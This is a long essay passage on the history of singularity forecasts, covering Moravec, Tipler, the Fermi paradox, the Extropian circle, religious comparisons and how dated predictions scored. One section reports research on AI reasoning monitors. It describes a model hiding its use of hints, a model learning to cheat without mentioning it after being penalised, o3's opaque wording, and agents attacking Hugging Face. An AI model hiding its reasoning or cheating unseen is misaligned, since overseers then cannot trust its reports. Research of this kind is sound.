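Moravec expected machines to leave the Earth for a practical reason: nearly everything they could use is elsewhere. The Earth has only about three millionths of the solar system's mass. Moravec estimated that a human mind, with a simulated body and surroundings, would take 10^18 bits, and a city of a million such people 10^24. If every hundred atoms held one bit, the matter of the solar system would have room for 10^30 cities, far more than there are stars in the visible universe.

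Moravec thought people who uploaded themselves could follow the machines but would do badly among them. He compared a human mind with a simulated body to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, the mind would have to give up first its simulated body and then its old ways of thinking, until nothing human remained.

In his 1991 essay, Moravec expected the machines to leave the Earth as a nature preserve, but the reasoning in *Pigs in Cyberspace* makes this look unstable, because a preserve is undeveloped land. There he predicted that less and less of the machines' territory would be undeveloped, and that they would compete by using what they had more intensively. If the machines began with a billionth of the material outside the Earth and doubled their share every two years, they would have all of it within about 60 years, and the Earth would then be the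 only unused piece. Elon University's collection of old predictions includes a similar one by Moravec, in which abandoned research colonies in space turn all the local materials into more machines.

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler assumed that the universe would eventually collapse, and that intelligent life would have spread through all of it by then. Life could draw unlimited energy from the collapse by making it go faster in some directions than in others, and so fit an infinite amount of thought into a finite time. Tipler called the end of this process the Omega Point. He expected the machines there, which would have completely outgrown humans, to recreate everyone who had ever lived.

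Unlike most writers on the subject, Tipler made testable predictions. His theory required the universe to eventually collapse and the Higgs boson, which had not yet been found, to have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts, give or take 20. In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, and in 2012 physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson, with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts. Tipler has argued that life could still reverse the expansion, but few physicists take this seriously.

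### Why nobody sees any aliens

If machines usually outgrow their makers and leave, that might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. In his mid-1990s interview with Kelly, Vinge mentioned two possible explanations: civilisations destroy themselves, or they become so weird that nobody can interact with them. He said he had come to give the second more weight "because I can see us becoming weird". He later told Strange Horizons that the singularity was a mystery about our near future, while the absence of aliens was a mystery about interstellar space.

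Bostrom disagreed in the 1998 discussion. He predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spread in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Its values would determine what it built, but it would need matter and energy for almost any purpose. It would therefore rearrange whatever it reached, however strange its thoughts were, and the changes ought to be visible.

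Withdrawal can explain why we see no other civilisations only if nearly everyone withdraws. If a thousand civilisations had produced superintelligence and 99 per cent of them had left, the other ten would still be expanding. Even a single group that stayed behind when the rest of its civilisation left could fill a galaxy. In his 1998 replies to the commentators, Vinge wrote that self-destruction would explain the Fermi paradox better than the singularity does.

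In a 2012 paper on what he called the transcension hypothesis, the American futurist John Smart tried to explain why every civilisation would leave. He argued that advanced systems keep getting smaller, denser and faster, so civilisations end up in tiny regions resembling black holes and effectively drop out of our universe. This fits Moravec's point about distance, since a fast mind spread across the galaxy would wait aeons to hear from its other parts. David Brin had already used black holes as the way out in his 1998 novel *Heaven's Reach*.

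Distance explains why one mind would stay compact, but not why it wouldn't send out machines to collect material. No one knows how a mind could survive in such a place, or how superintelligences could leak out of the universe. In his reply to Damien Sullivan, Vinge said the idea of leaking out no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him, but he put it in a different category from the progress he was forecasting.

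As a test, Smart suggested that astronomers should one day pick up stray radio signals from young civilisations and then notice that the signals reliably stop. So far they have found no such signals. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for the waste heat of very large civilisations in about 100,000 galaxies and found none where a civilisation seemed to be using nearly all the starlight. That counts slightly against Bostrom's view, but a wave of expansion moving at almost the speed of light would reach us soon after we first saw it, so we would expect to see few of them on the way.

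There may also be no other civilizations. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord recalculated the chances that any exist, using the full range of scientific uncertainty about matters such as how life begins instead of single best guesses. They found a substantial probability that humans are alone in the observable universe. If so, we can't infer anything from the silence about what superintelligences do.

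### Those who leave still need supplies

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, raised a more practical objection in Hanson's discussion. He thought that most people would take no part in a singularity, and that those who did would meet a "resistive term" of glitches, power failures and other friction. They might have thoughts we could not understand, but they would still have to supply themselves and fend off "the slings and arrows of outraged humanity". Any physical power they had would depend on dealing with everyone else.

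Vinge answered that such beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure. Nielsen had suggested that machines might fill a niche people hardly use, and Vinge gave the surface of a neutron star as an example, because data could move faster there. But he thought some might stay behind as "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains".

That last remark makes the withdrawal scenario less reassuring. People whose superintelligence had left would still know how to build another, and they would try to make one that stayed. A company would treat a model that fell silent like Golem as a failed product and retrain it. After a few departures, the machines still on Earth would be those that people had managed to keep or whose goals required something here.

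So far the evidence favours Benford. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds had used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. AI systems run no part of this supply chain by themselves, and each generation of models has needed more chips and electricity.

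Public outrage has also appeared, mostly at planning meetings about data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion worth of data centres that opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. People objected to the noise, the water use and the effect on electricity bills.

Partly to get around such limits, several companies now want to put data centres in orbit. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. That month Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Musk, who runs SpaceX, said soon afterwards that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years.

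A large data centre in space would be hard to cool, because in a vacuum it can get rid of heat only by radiating it. At around room temperature, a panel that radiates from both sides sheds less than a kilowatt per square metre. A centre as large as Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, would therefore need more than a square kilometre of these panels, plus nearly three square kilometres of solar panels if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into power. Building one is not impossible, but rockets would have to carry all the equipment up, and nobody would be there to replace broken chips.

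Moravec was right that the energy and room in space would attract this industry. But these satellites would come from factories on Earth and serve customers on Earth. To leave in his sense, machines would have to mine, manufacture and repair things in space without help, and nobody has built anything close to that.

### Goldfish and general language

Vinge also believed that people could not understand a superintelligence even if it stayed. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge compared this to a goldfish trying to understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He thought he held this view more strongly than most.

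Hanson replied that a smarter mind need not baffle a less intelligent one. Goldfish do not understand us, he argued, because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. Humans have a general language, in which they can express almost any claim, and sciences that describe how minds work. With enough detail, one can explain things even to a very stupid computer, provided it is general in the same way. Hanson admitted that the best new minds might require concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw no reason why someone could not explain them to us. He thought a group might be able to handle complexity that was too much for one person.

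Finney doubted that the comparison worked even for animals. Butterflies don't understand people, but they avoid them, and so predict human behavior correctly at the level that matters to butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with humans. People might likewise predict some of a superintelligence's actions without understanding its thoughts. Bostrom similarly distinguished knowing what a being will do from knowing what it is like to be that being.

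Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and suggested a kind of superintelligence that would be fairly easy to imagine. Its conscious part might be no smarter than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition, fed by a vast amount of unconscious processing. Hanson wrote to the list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. This left the claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable", which is hard to dispute or test.

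Current AI systems allow a partial test, because many write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This lets people look for bad intentions, although developers did not plan it as a safety measure. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and could suggest a motive that was easy to understand.

However, the written reasoning is not always a faithful account. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only 25 per cent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. The meanings of words can also drift. That year Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 used familiar words such as "watchers" and "vantage" in its reasoning in ways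 that were hard to interpret.

Other results are more hopeful. In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length, and that reinforcement learning at the scale they studied had not made monitoring much harder. Developers could still lose this ability to monitor reasoning if they switched to models that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Such models might be more efficient, but they would be a small step toward a machine like Golem.

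Researchers can also look inside the network. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the answer while another works out the last digit. When asked how it did the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. The researchers' account was more accurate than the model's own, which is the kind of result Hanson expected from a science of mind. But their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Haiku was a small model even then.

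These failures are not much like the goldfish's, because people could understand what had happened once they found out. The models had hidden something, used odd words or done a simple task in an unfamiliar way. Mathematics may soon provide a harder test. A person can follow any single step of a Lean proof, however clever the machine that wrote it, but a proof with a million steps could be correct without showing anyone why the result is true.

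## The people who made the predictions and the comparison with religion

Most of the people who predicted the singularity had read one another's work, and many corresponded, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Critics have compared them to a religious sect, as have several of the predictors themselves.

### How the ideas travelled

The idea of the singularity appeared in science fiction magazines before it had a name. In 1966 *Analog* published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. When Vinge tried a similar story about a human, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it and told him that nobody could write it. That rejection may have led to Vinge's later complaint in *Omni* that novelists could no longer imagine the future.

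In the late 1980s Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Moravec's *Mind Children* offered readers arguments as well as stories, and some of those readers became the Extropians. They took their name from "extropy", which they used to mean the opposite of entropy, and most of them wanted to abolish government and end ageing. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), Max More and a friend printed 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. The Extropians started an e-mail list in 1991 and held their first conference in 1994.

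More, who was still using his original surname, O'Connor, reviewed *Mind Children* in the second issue of *Extropy*. According to Reboil's wiki entry *Extropy*, the magazine had 17 issues and published two articles each by Moravec and Benford. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists ten basic books, including *Engines of Creation*, *Mind Children* and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

The Extropians had only about 360 paying members and another 500 people on their mailing list when *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) described a meeting in a Los Angeles flat for the British newspaper *The Observer*. The headline called them a cult, but McClellan noticed that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

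Kurzweil's books reached a much larger audience. In 2011 *Time* put his forecast on its cover under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

### Who took part in 1998

The circle came closest to examining itself in Hanson's discussion of Vinge's paper. There were thirteen commentators, most of whom also wrote for the Extropians list: Benford, Bostrom, Brin, Broderick, Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, More, Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Hanson had also invited some eminent people from outside the list, including the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Gunther Stent. None of them commented, and neither did Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI.

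The open discussion that followed drew no wider a range of people. Finney and seven others wrote the fifteen selected posts. Six of the eight were on Hanson's invitation list and another was Vinge, so Michael Lorrey was the only newcomer. Hanson had hoped that discussing one person's version of the singularity would keep everyone on topic. In a post that Yudkowsky answered on 11 September, Hanson admitted that this had worked only partly, because many people preferred to talk about their own version. Fifteen years later, More thought well enough of the exchange to reprint eight of the contributions as a chapter by Brin and colleagues in a transhumanist anthology he edited with his wife, Natasha Vita-More.

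The participants had strongly influenced one another. Yudkowsky wrote that he learned how he would spend the rest of his life when he read Vinge's *True Names*, and that Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was "exactly my own guess". Vinge had based his range largely on Moravec's hardware trend, and Bostrom's forecast also started from Moravec's estimate of the brain, so the agreement among these forecasts was not independent confirmation. If Moravec had misjudged the retina, all these dates would have been wrong.

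Muehlhauser (2016) found a similarly narrow range of forecasters in a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Three groups made 46 of them, about 70 per cent. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurists who gathered on the Extropians list and its successors, and 23 from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collection has only three forecasts from the years between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's.

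The search may account for some of this narrowness. Contractors assembled the collection while working with an institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that the institute had created. Muehlhauser suspected that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a different set. Kruel's interviewees were varied, though, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, so the three groups did not all belong to one circle. The 70 per cent is better evidence that the collection is unrepresentative than that hardly anyone else made predictions.

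### Salvation and apocalypse

In 1998, David Brin put the singularity in a long line of hopes for human transcendence. He wrote that people had once sought a higher state through prayer or moral discipline, and that for the past century some had sought it through knowledge and skill instead. He called this "techno-transcendentalism", and his examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, and space colonies. He thought such dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society, which tends to be unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

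Brin then said that he too believed a singularity was coming, because the alternative was "too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity. This may be a good reason to hope for a singularity, but not to expect one, and it is the kind of thinking he had just described.

Other insiders also made the comparison with religion. More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian hopes for the apocalypse, and that its attraction was a reason to examine it critically. Yudkowsky called the final stage the "Techno-Rapture", apparently without irony. The best-known version of the comparison is the joke "the Rapture for nerds", which refers to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. People often quote it as the novelist Ken MacLeod's own view, but The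 Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes it to a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998).

Sandberg made a more practical complaint, which both Broderick and Hanson quoted. He thought the most dangerous version of the singularity was the one in which people become something completely unknowable. He said discussions of it tended to end with someone saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as believers end an argument by calling something the will of God. He thought it also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the event as destiny. Hanson reported that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what would follow, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that in a slow transition it would be "a matter of life and death".

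The fullest academic version of the comparison is *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. Geraci argued that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel trapped in a divided world, where good struggles with evil or the mind with a failing body. They expect a new world to replace it soon, and expect to live there forever in better bodies. Geraci also did fieldwork at the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked. Most of the researchers he met were busy with practical problems and gave these prophecies little thought. He concluded that the prophecies mattered mainly in popular books, where they won prestige and money for the field. He found more enthusiasm in the virtual world Second Life, including among residents who hoped to move there permanently by uploading their minds.

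His account fits uploading well but the extermination scenario badly. A Christian apocalypse has a judge and rewards the faithful, but in a scenario where a machine turns the universe into, for example, park benches, nobody deserves or gains anything. The pattern may also be too general to be distinctively religious. In *The Technological Singularity*, Stephens (2015) traces the idea to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected human minds to converge on a point resembling the mind of God. Stephens also finds the same pattern in Hegel and Marx.

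Goertzel, who knew some of the Extropians, was more interested in what the movement did for its members than in its doctrine. He thought it gave them a simple, optimistic view of the world and the company of people who shared it, which spared them the ambiguities of ordinary life. His main example was his friend Chislenko, though he warned against generalising from one person.

### What the comparison can show

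The origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who gave the Big Bang its name, disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. Lemaître was right that the universe began hot and dense, which physicists established by detecting the leftover radiation.

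Vinge gave a similar answer, but he took the psychology seriously. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs", and he thought researchers who denied having any bias were deceiving themselves. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and inevitable. Vinge felt drawn to this, but noted that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims. He added that such claims are sometimes true, so one has to watch what happens.

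The comparison can still help explain which outcomes people wrote about. Heaven and the end of the world make better stories than a century of uneven change, and readers already know those stories. This may be why abundance, extinction and departure got so much attention and More's "Surge" got so little. But the forecasters also had an ordinary reason to expect extreme outcomes, since a machine that could outthink all of humanity would probably have very large effects. The religious parallel is therefore a reason to look for neglected middle cases, but it cannot show that the extreme ones are impossible.

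Critics also claim that prophets tend to date the event they predict just within their own lifetimes. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab listed colleagues who had predicted uploading and found that their predicted dates fell at about the time each would turn 70. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar, and Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law. The forecasts below fit it only loosely.

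| Forecaster and year of birth | Forecast | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1916 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | 84 |
| Vinge, 1944 | Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | 61 to 86 |
| De Garis, 1947 | War over AI after 2050 | Over 100 |
| Moravec, 1948 | Robots with human intelligence common by 2038 | 90 |
| Kurzweil, 1948 | Singularity in 2045 | 97 |
| Bostrom, 1973 | Superintelligence by about 2033 | 60 |
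| Yudkowsky, 1979 | Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | 26 to 51 |

Good's date and the end of Vinge's range each fall near the end of a long life for the man who predicted it. Vinge died in 2024, aged 79. Moravec and Kurzweil would have to live unusually long to reach their predicted dates, which Kurzweil has tried to do by taking large numbers of supplements every day. The two youngest did not need a date near the end of their lives.

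Such a list can't settle the question, because most thirty-year-olds will live to see the date of a thirty-year forecast. A better test is whether older forecasters expect AI sooner, as they would if they were hoping to see it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no support for the law when they tested it in 2012 on an earlier version of the collection that Muehlhauser discussed. The research group AI Impacts later found almost no relation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they expected AI to be. Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the forecasts put AI between 15 and 25 years away, which suggests that forecasters prefer a convenient distance, regardless of when they would die.

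The collection is small and unrepresentative, so this evidence is not strong. Maes's observation was also about people who hoped to be uploaded, and they had more to gain from an early date than someone predicting an intelligent machine. It could be true of them but not of AI forecasters in general.

### What became of the circle

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Goertzel, it grew out of discussions on a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran for people who wanted to bring the singularity about. It set out to write a "seed AI", a modest program able to improve its own code. As Yudkowsky lost his early faith in intelligence, the institute turned to studying how to make such a program safe. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

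Bostrom took a more academic route. He and the philosopher David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which later employed Sandberg and Drexler. Oxford closed the institute in 2024. Two other contributors to the Extropian magazine, Finney and Nick Szabo, are now better known for their work on digital money. In 2009, Finney received the first bitcoin payment.

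The circle's greatest influence was on the companies that now build AI. Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel and taken part in one of Yudkowsky's mailing lists. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and Thiel became an early backer of their company, DeepMind. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* a few months before he helped found OpenAI in 2015. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

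Yudkowsky did not want this, and has said that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. Altman's remark was partly a taunt, so he may have exaggerated. Chips, data and the success of neural networks would probably have attracted investors anyway, though perhaps some years later and with different people in charge.

Many of the people who now measure AI also come from this community. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had written for Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he studied old forecasts for Open Philanthropy. These connections are a good reason to want other people to repeat the measurements, but they do not make the results wrong. Muehlhauser, for example, pointed out the bias in a collection that the institute had paid for.

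Some critics think the influence has been harmful. In 2020 a writer in the magazine Current Affairs argued that fear of superintelligence distracted people from surveillance, biased algorithms and badly paid data work. The writer compared the case for worrying to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite, and concluded that "what begins in rationalism ends in faith". The essay's technical judgments have aged badly. The writer reassured readers that computers were nowhere near able to write articles for the magazine, and cited Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, as having little concern about superintelligence, but Bengio changed his mind in 2023. The harms described in the essay were real, though, and did not depend on how capable AI would become.

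In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued more broadly in *The TESCREAL bundle* that seven overlapping movements inherited the aims of twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build general AI. The acronym stands for these movements, which include transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. Part of this history is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a message he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s, which contained a racial slur and a claim that black people were less intelligent.

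James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already attacked the acronym in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory because it grouped people with incompatible views and ignored transhumanists who favoured public health care and equality. The people it groups together do disagree sharply about AI. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop large training runs, while others who share his intellectual background run the companies doing that training. This shared background can explain why they argue in the same terms, but not why they reached opposite conclusions.

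Gebru and Torres also recommended that developers build systems for defined purposes, since nobody can thoroughly test a system meant to do everything. Engineers can judge that proposal without knowing what anyone on the mailing list believed.

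## How the dated predictions scored

Anyone can check a dated prediction if it is clear what should happen and by when. The table lists the main dated predictions from the 1980s and 1990s, along with a forecast Good made in 1965. Solomonoff gave intervals instead of calendar years, so his dates in the table are counted from 1985, when he wrote.

| Author and year | Claim | Date or window | Status in October 2026 |
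|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "More probable than not" that somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A general theory of problem solving | 1986 to 2035, most likely 1987 to 2010 | Disputed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A machine that reads almost any English text and can use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after the theory | Came true in the early 2020s, without an agreed theory |
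| Solomonoff, 1985 | A machine near the human level at solving problems in its own fields, such as mathematics | A few years after that | Arguably true in parts of mathematics |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists | About 10 years after that | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | Before 2010 | Came true by 2004 |
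| Moravec, 1988 | A $1,000 personal computer does the same | By 2030 | Came true in 2017, if a graphics card counts |
| Vinge, 1993 | He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came outside this window | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, late 1990s | "Singularity 2005" | 2005 | Missed, though he called it a target |
| Warwick, 1997 | Machines more intelligent than humans dominate them | By 2050 | Open |
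| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots with minds like a lizard's do simple chores | By 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1999 | A freely moving robot has the intellect of a human | By 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open, though programs have passed short versions |

Solomonoff's reasons have held up better than the sequence he predicted. He thought a general theory was the main bottleneck, but developers built machines that read English without agreeing on one. But he argued that a machine would have to learn language, because word meanings vary too subtly with context for programmers to write down all the rules. He also saw that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but copying it would be cheap.

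Solomonoff was too optimistic about prices. He thought hardware equal to a human brain might cost several hundred thousand dollars by 2005. Moravec noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed just over 10 trillion operations per second, for a record low price of about six million dollars. This fulfilled Moravec's 1988 forecast for supercomputers, but the machine still cost perhaps twenty times Solomonoff's price, even on Moravec's lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

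### What counts as a miss

Good's forecast looks like the clearest failure in the table. Muehlhauser collected Good's other dates, which have also passed. In 1959, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962, he predicted the intelligence explosion for 1978 and put the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1994, plus or minus ten years.

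How wrong Good was in 1965 depends on what he meant by "more probable than not". Meteorologists commonly grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. If Good meant 51 per cent, he scores 0.26, about the same as somebody who said 50 per cent. If he meant 90 per cent, he scores 0.81, which is very bad. A sceptic who said 10 per cent scores 0.01. One event isn't enough to tell which of them had the better judgement, since things with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happen. That would take many forecasts from each person, and none of the writers in the table made enough with probabilities attached.

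Vinge's forecast also lacks a probability, because "surprised" could mean that he gave the other years a chance of 1 per cent or 20. Half of the forecast has already come true, since no singularity happened before 2005. That half was less trivial than it sounds, because Yudkowsky was aiming for a singularity in 2005. Vinge stood by the range when he annotated the paper in 2003.

Some lists of failed predictions nevertheless mark Vinge wrong as of 2023, because the paper's abstract, dated March 1993, says "within thirty years." In the text, Vinge explained that he was naming actual years to avoid this kind of ambiguity. The abstract also concerns the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, while the range of years in the text is for the event itself. It seems fairer to judge him by the more careful statement in the text, which leaves him just over four years.

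Some of his other signs are nearly impossible to score. For example, he expected ideas to spread ever faster as the singularity approached, but there is no agreed way to measure how fast they spread. He thought radical ideas already became familiar in about eighteen months, where they had once taken decades, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

### Kurzweil's lists for 2009 and 2019

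Kurzweil made far more checkable predictions than anyone else in the group. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has separate lists for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) split the 2009 list into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged on a five-point scale. Each volunteer got the statements in a random order and judged as many as they could. One person judged all 172, and together they made 531 judgements, or about three per statement. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The researchers asked the volunteers to consider whether it would have helped somebody in 1999 to plan for the future, rather than whether it sounded impressive afterwards.

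Stuart Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements. Most of the volunteers judged every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results in the second column.

| Volunteers' judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
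| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Excluding undecided judgements, about 48 per cent were favourable for the 2009 predictions and about 26 per cent for the 2019 predictions. Part of the drop is probably because the 2019 predictions looked twenty years ahead instead of ten. The scoring rules may also have contributed, because the volunteers gave the 2009 predictions two extra years but judged the 2019 predictions as of 2019.

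Kurzweil's own figures are much higher. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combines the first two groups to get 86 per cent. In an earlier count he had given himself 102 out of 108.

The scores differ mainly because of how he read his predictions. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He had predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and he counted this as true because a few existed, mostly for soldiers. Each of these readings is defensible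 on its own. But someone who read the book in 1999 and planned a business around computerised clothing would have been disappointed, and Armstrong's volunteers judged the predictions by that standard.

He also counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if it was a few years from coming true, arguing that the book made its predictions by decade, not by year. A few years is a reasonable allowance for a prediction about 2099 but a large one for a forecast ten years ahead. Armstrong's volunteers allowed only two years.

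The volunteers' judgments were also imperfect. *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's own account of the results, reports that a second group, on a site where people earned points for good works, rated only 30 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. It also says that when Armstrong first judged ten statements himself, he found five at least partly true. The second group didn't work blind or in a random order, so its result deserves less weight, but the gap shows how much the score depends on who does the judging. Some volunteers may also have missed technology that already existed, which would have lowered Kurzweil's score unfairly.

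Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive, given how specific many of the statements were. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggested to them that he did not learn much from his mistakes. They also tested his reasoning by imagining different histories. A meteor strike could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed the industrial revolution, so it is hard to believe in a law that fixes the timing of both. It is much harder to think of a small change that would have stopped computers from improving. They therefore recommended paying more attention to Kurzweil's model of computing than to his judgement.

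### Splitting, overlap and easy points

Percentages like these depend on how the scorer divides a paragraph into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list has these as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit for the passage even though he was marked wrong about intelligent roads. A forecaster can therefore get a higher score by adding a safe prediction to each risky one.

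Overlap can lower a score in the same way. In the 2019 exercise, the volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and judged them all false. The statements covered things such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images and body suits that reproduce touch. Kurzweil had made one large mistake about how fast this technology would improve and spread, and he lost points for it repeatedly. A reader of Armstrong's results gave the extreme case of somebody making a thousand predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes, which would almost certainly all be right or all be wrong.

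It is also hard to say what would count as a bad score. The statements did not each have an even chance of being true, so guessing would not produce 50 per cent. The 2019 volunteers gave their highest accuracy ratings to the predictions that the human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would remain a problem despite very strong encryption. The first may look obvious now, but many people in 1999 hoped for better. The best test would have been to ask ordinary readers in 1999 which predictions they believed, and compare their accuracy with Kurzweil's. Nobody seems to have done this at the time.

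*IEEE Spectrum*'s "Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism" was harsher than Armstrong. It argues that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often not very original, and that many of his other predictions had so many loopholes that they could hardly fail. The scores support this only in part. Independent judges marked nearly half of the statements for 2009 as false, which would have been difficult if the loopholes were that wide.

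### Predictions that came true late

Some of Kurzweil's predictions were wrong only because their dates were too early. According to Fortune (2017), when a journalist asked him in 2017 for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009. Waymo, a company that grew out of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eleven years after his date. His prediction also included intelligent roads, but these turned out to be unnecessary because Waymo's cars navigate ordinary roads with their own sensors and maps.

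He also expected translating telephones by 2009. He had a prototype in 2008, and by the end of 2009 phone apps could translate short spoken phrases. Apple added live translation of phone calls to the iPhone in September 2025, and glasses that display captions of speech went on sale in America the same month. In general, his predictions about software have been more accurate than those about hardware and bodies. For example, he expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon in ordinary computer chips by 2019, and they still have not.

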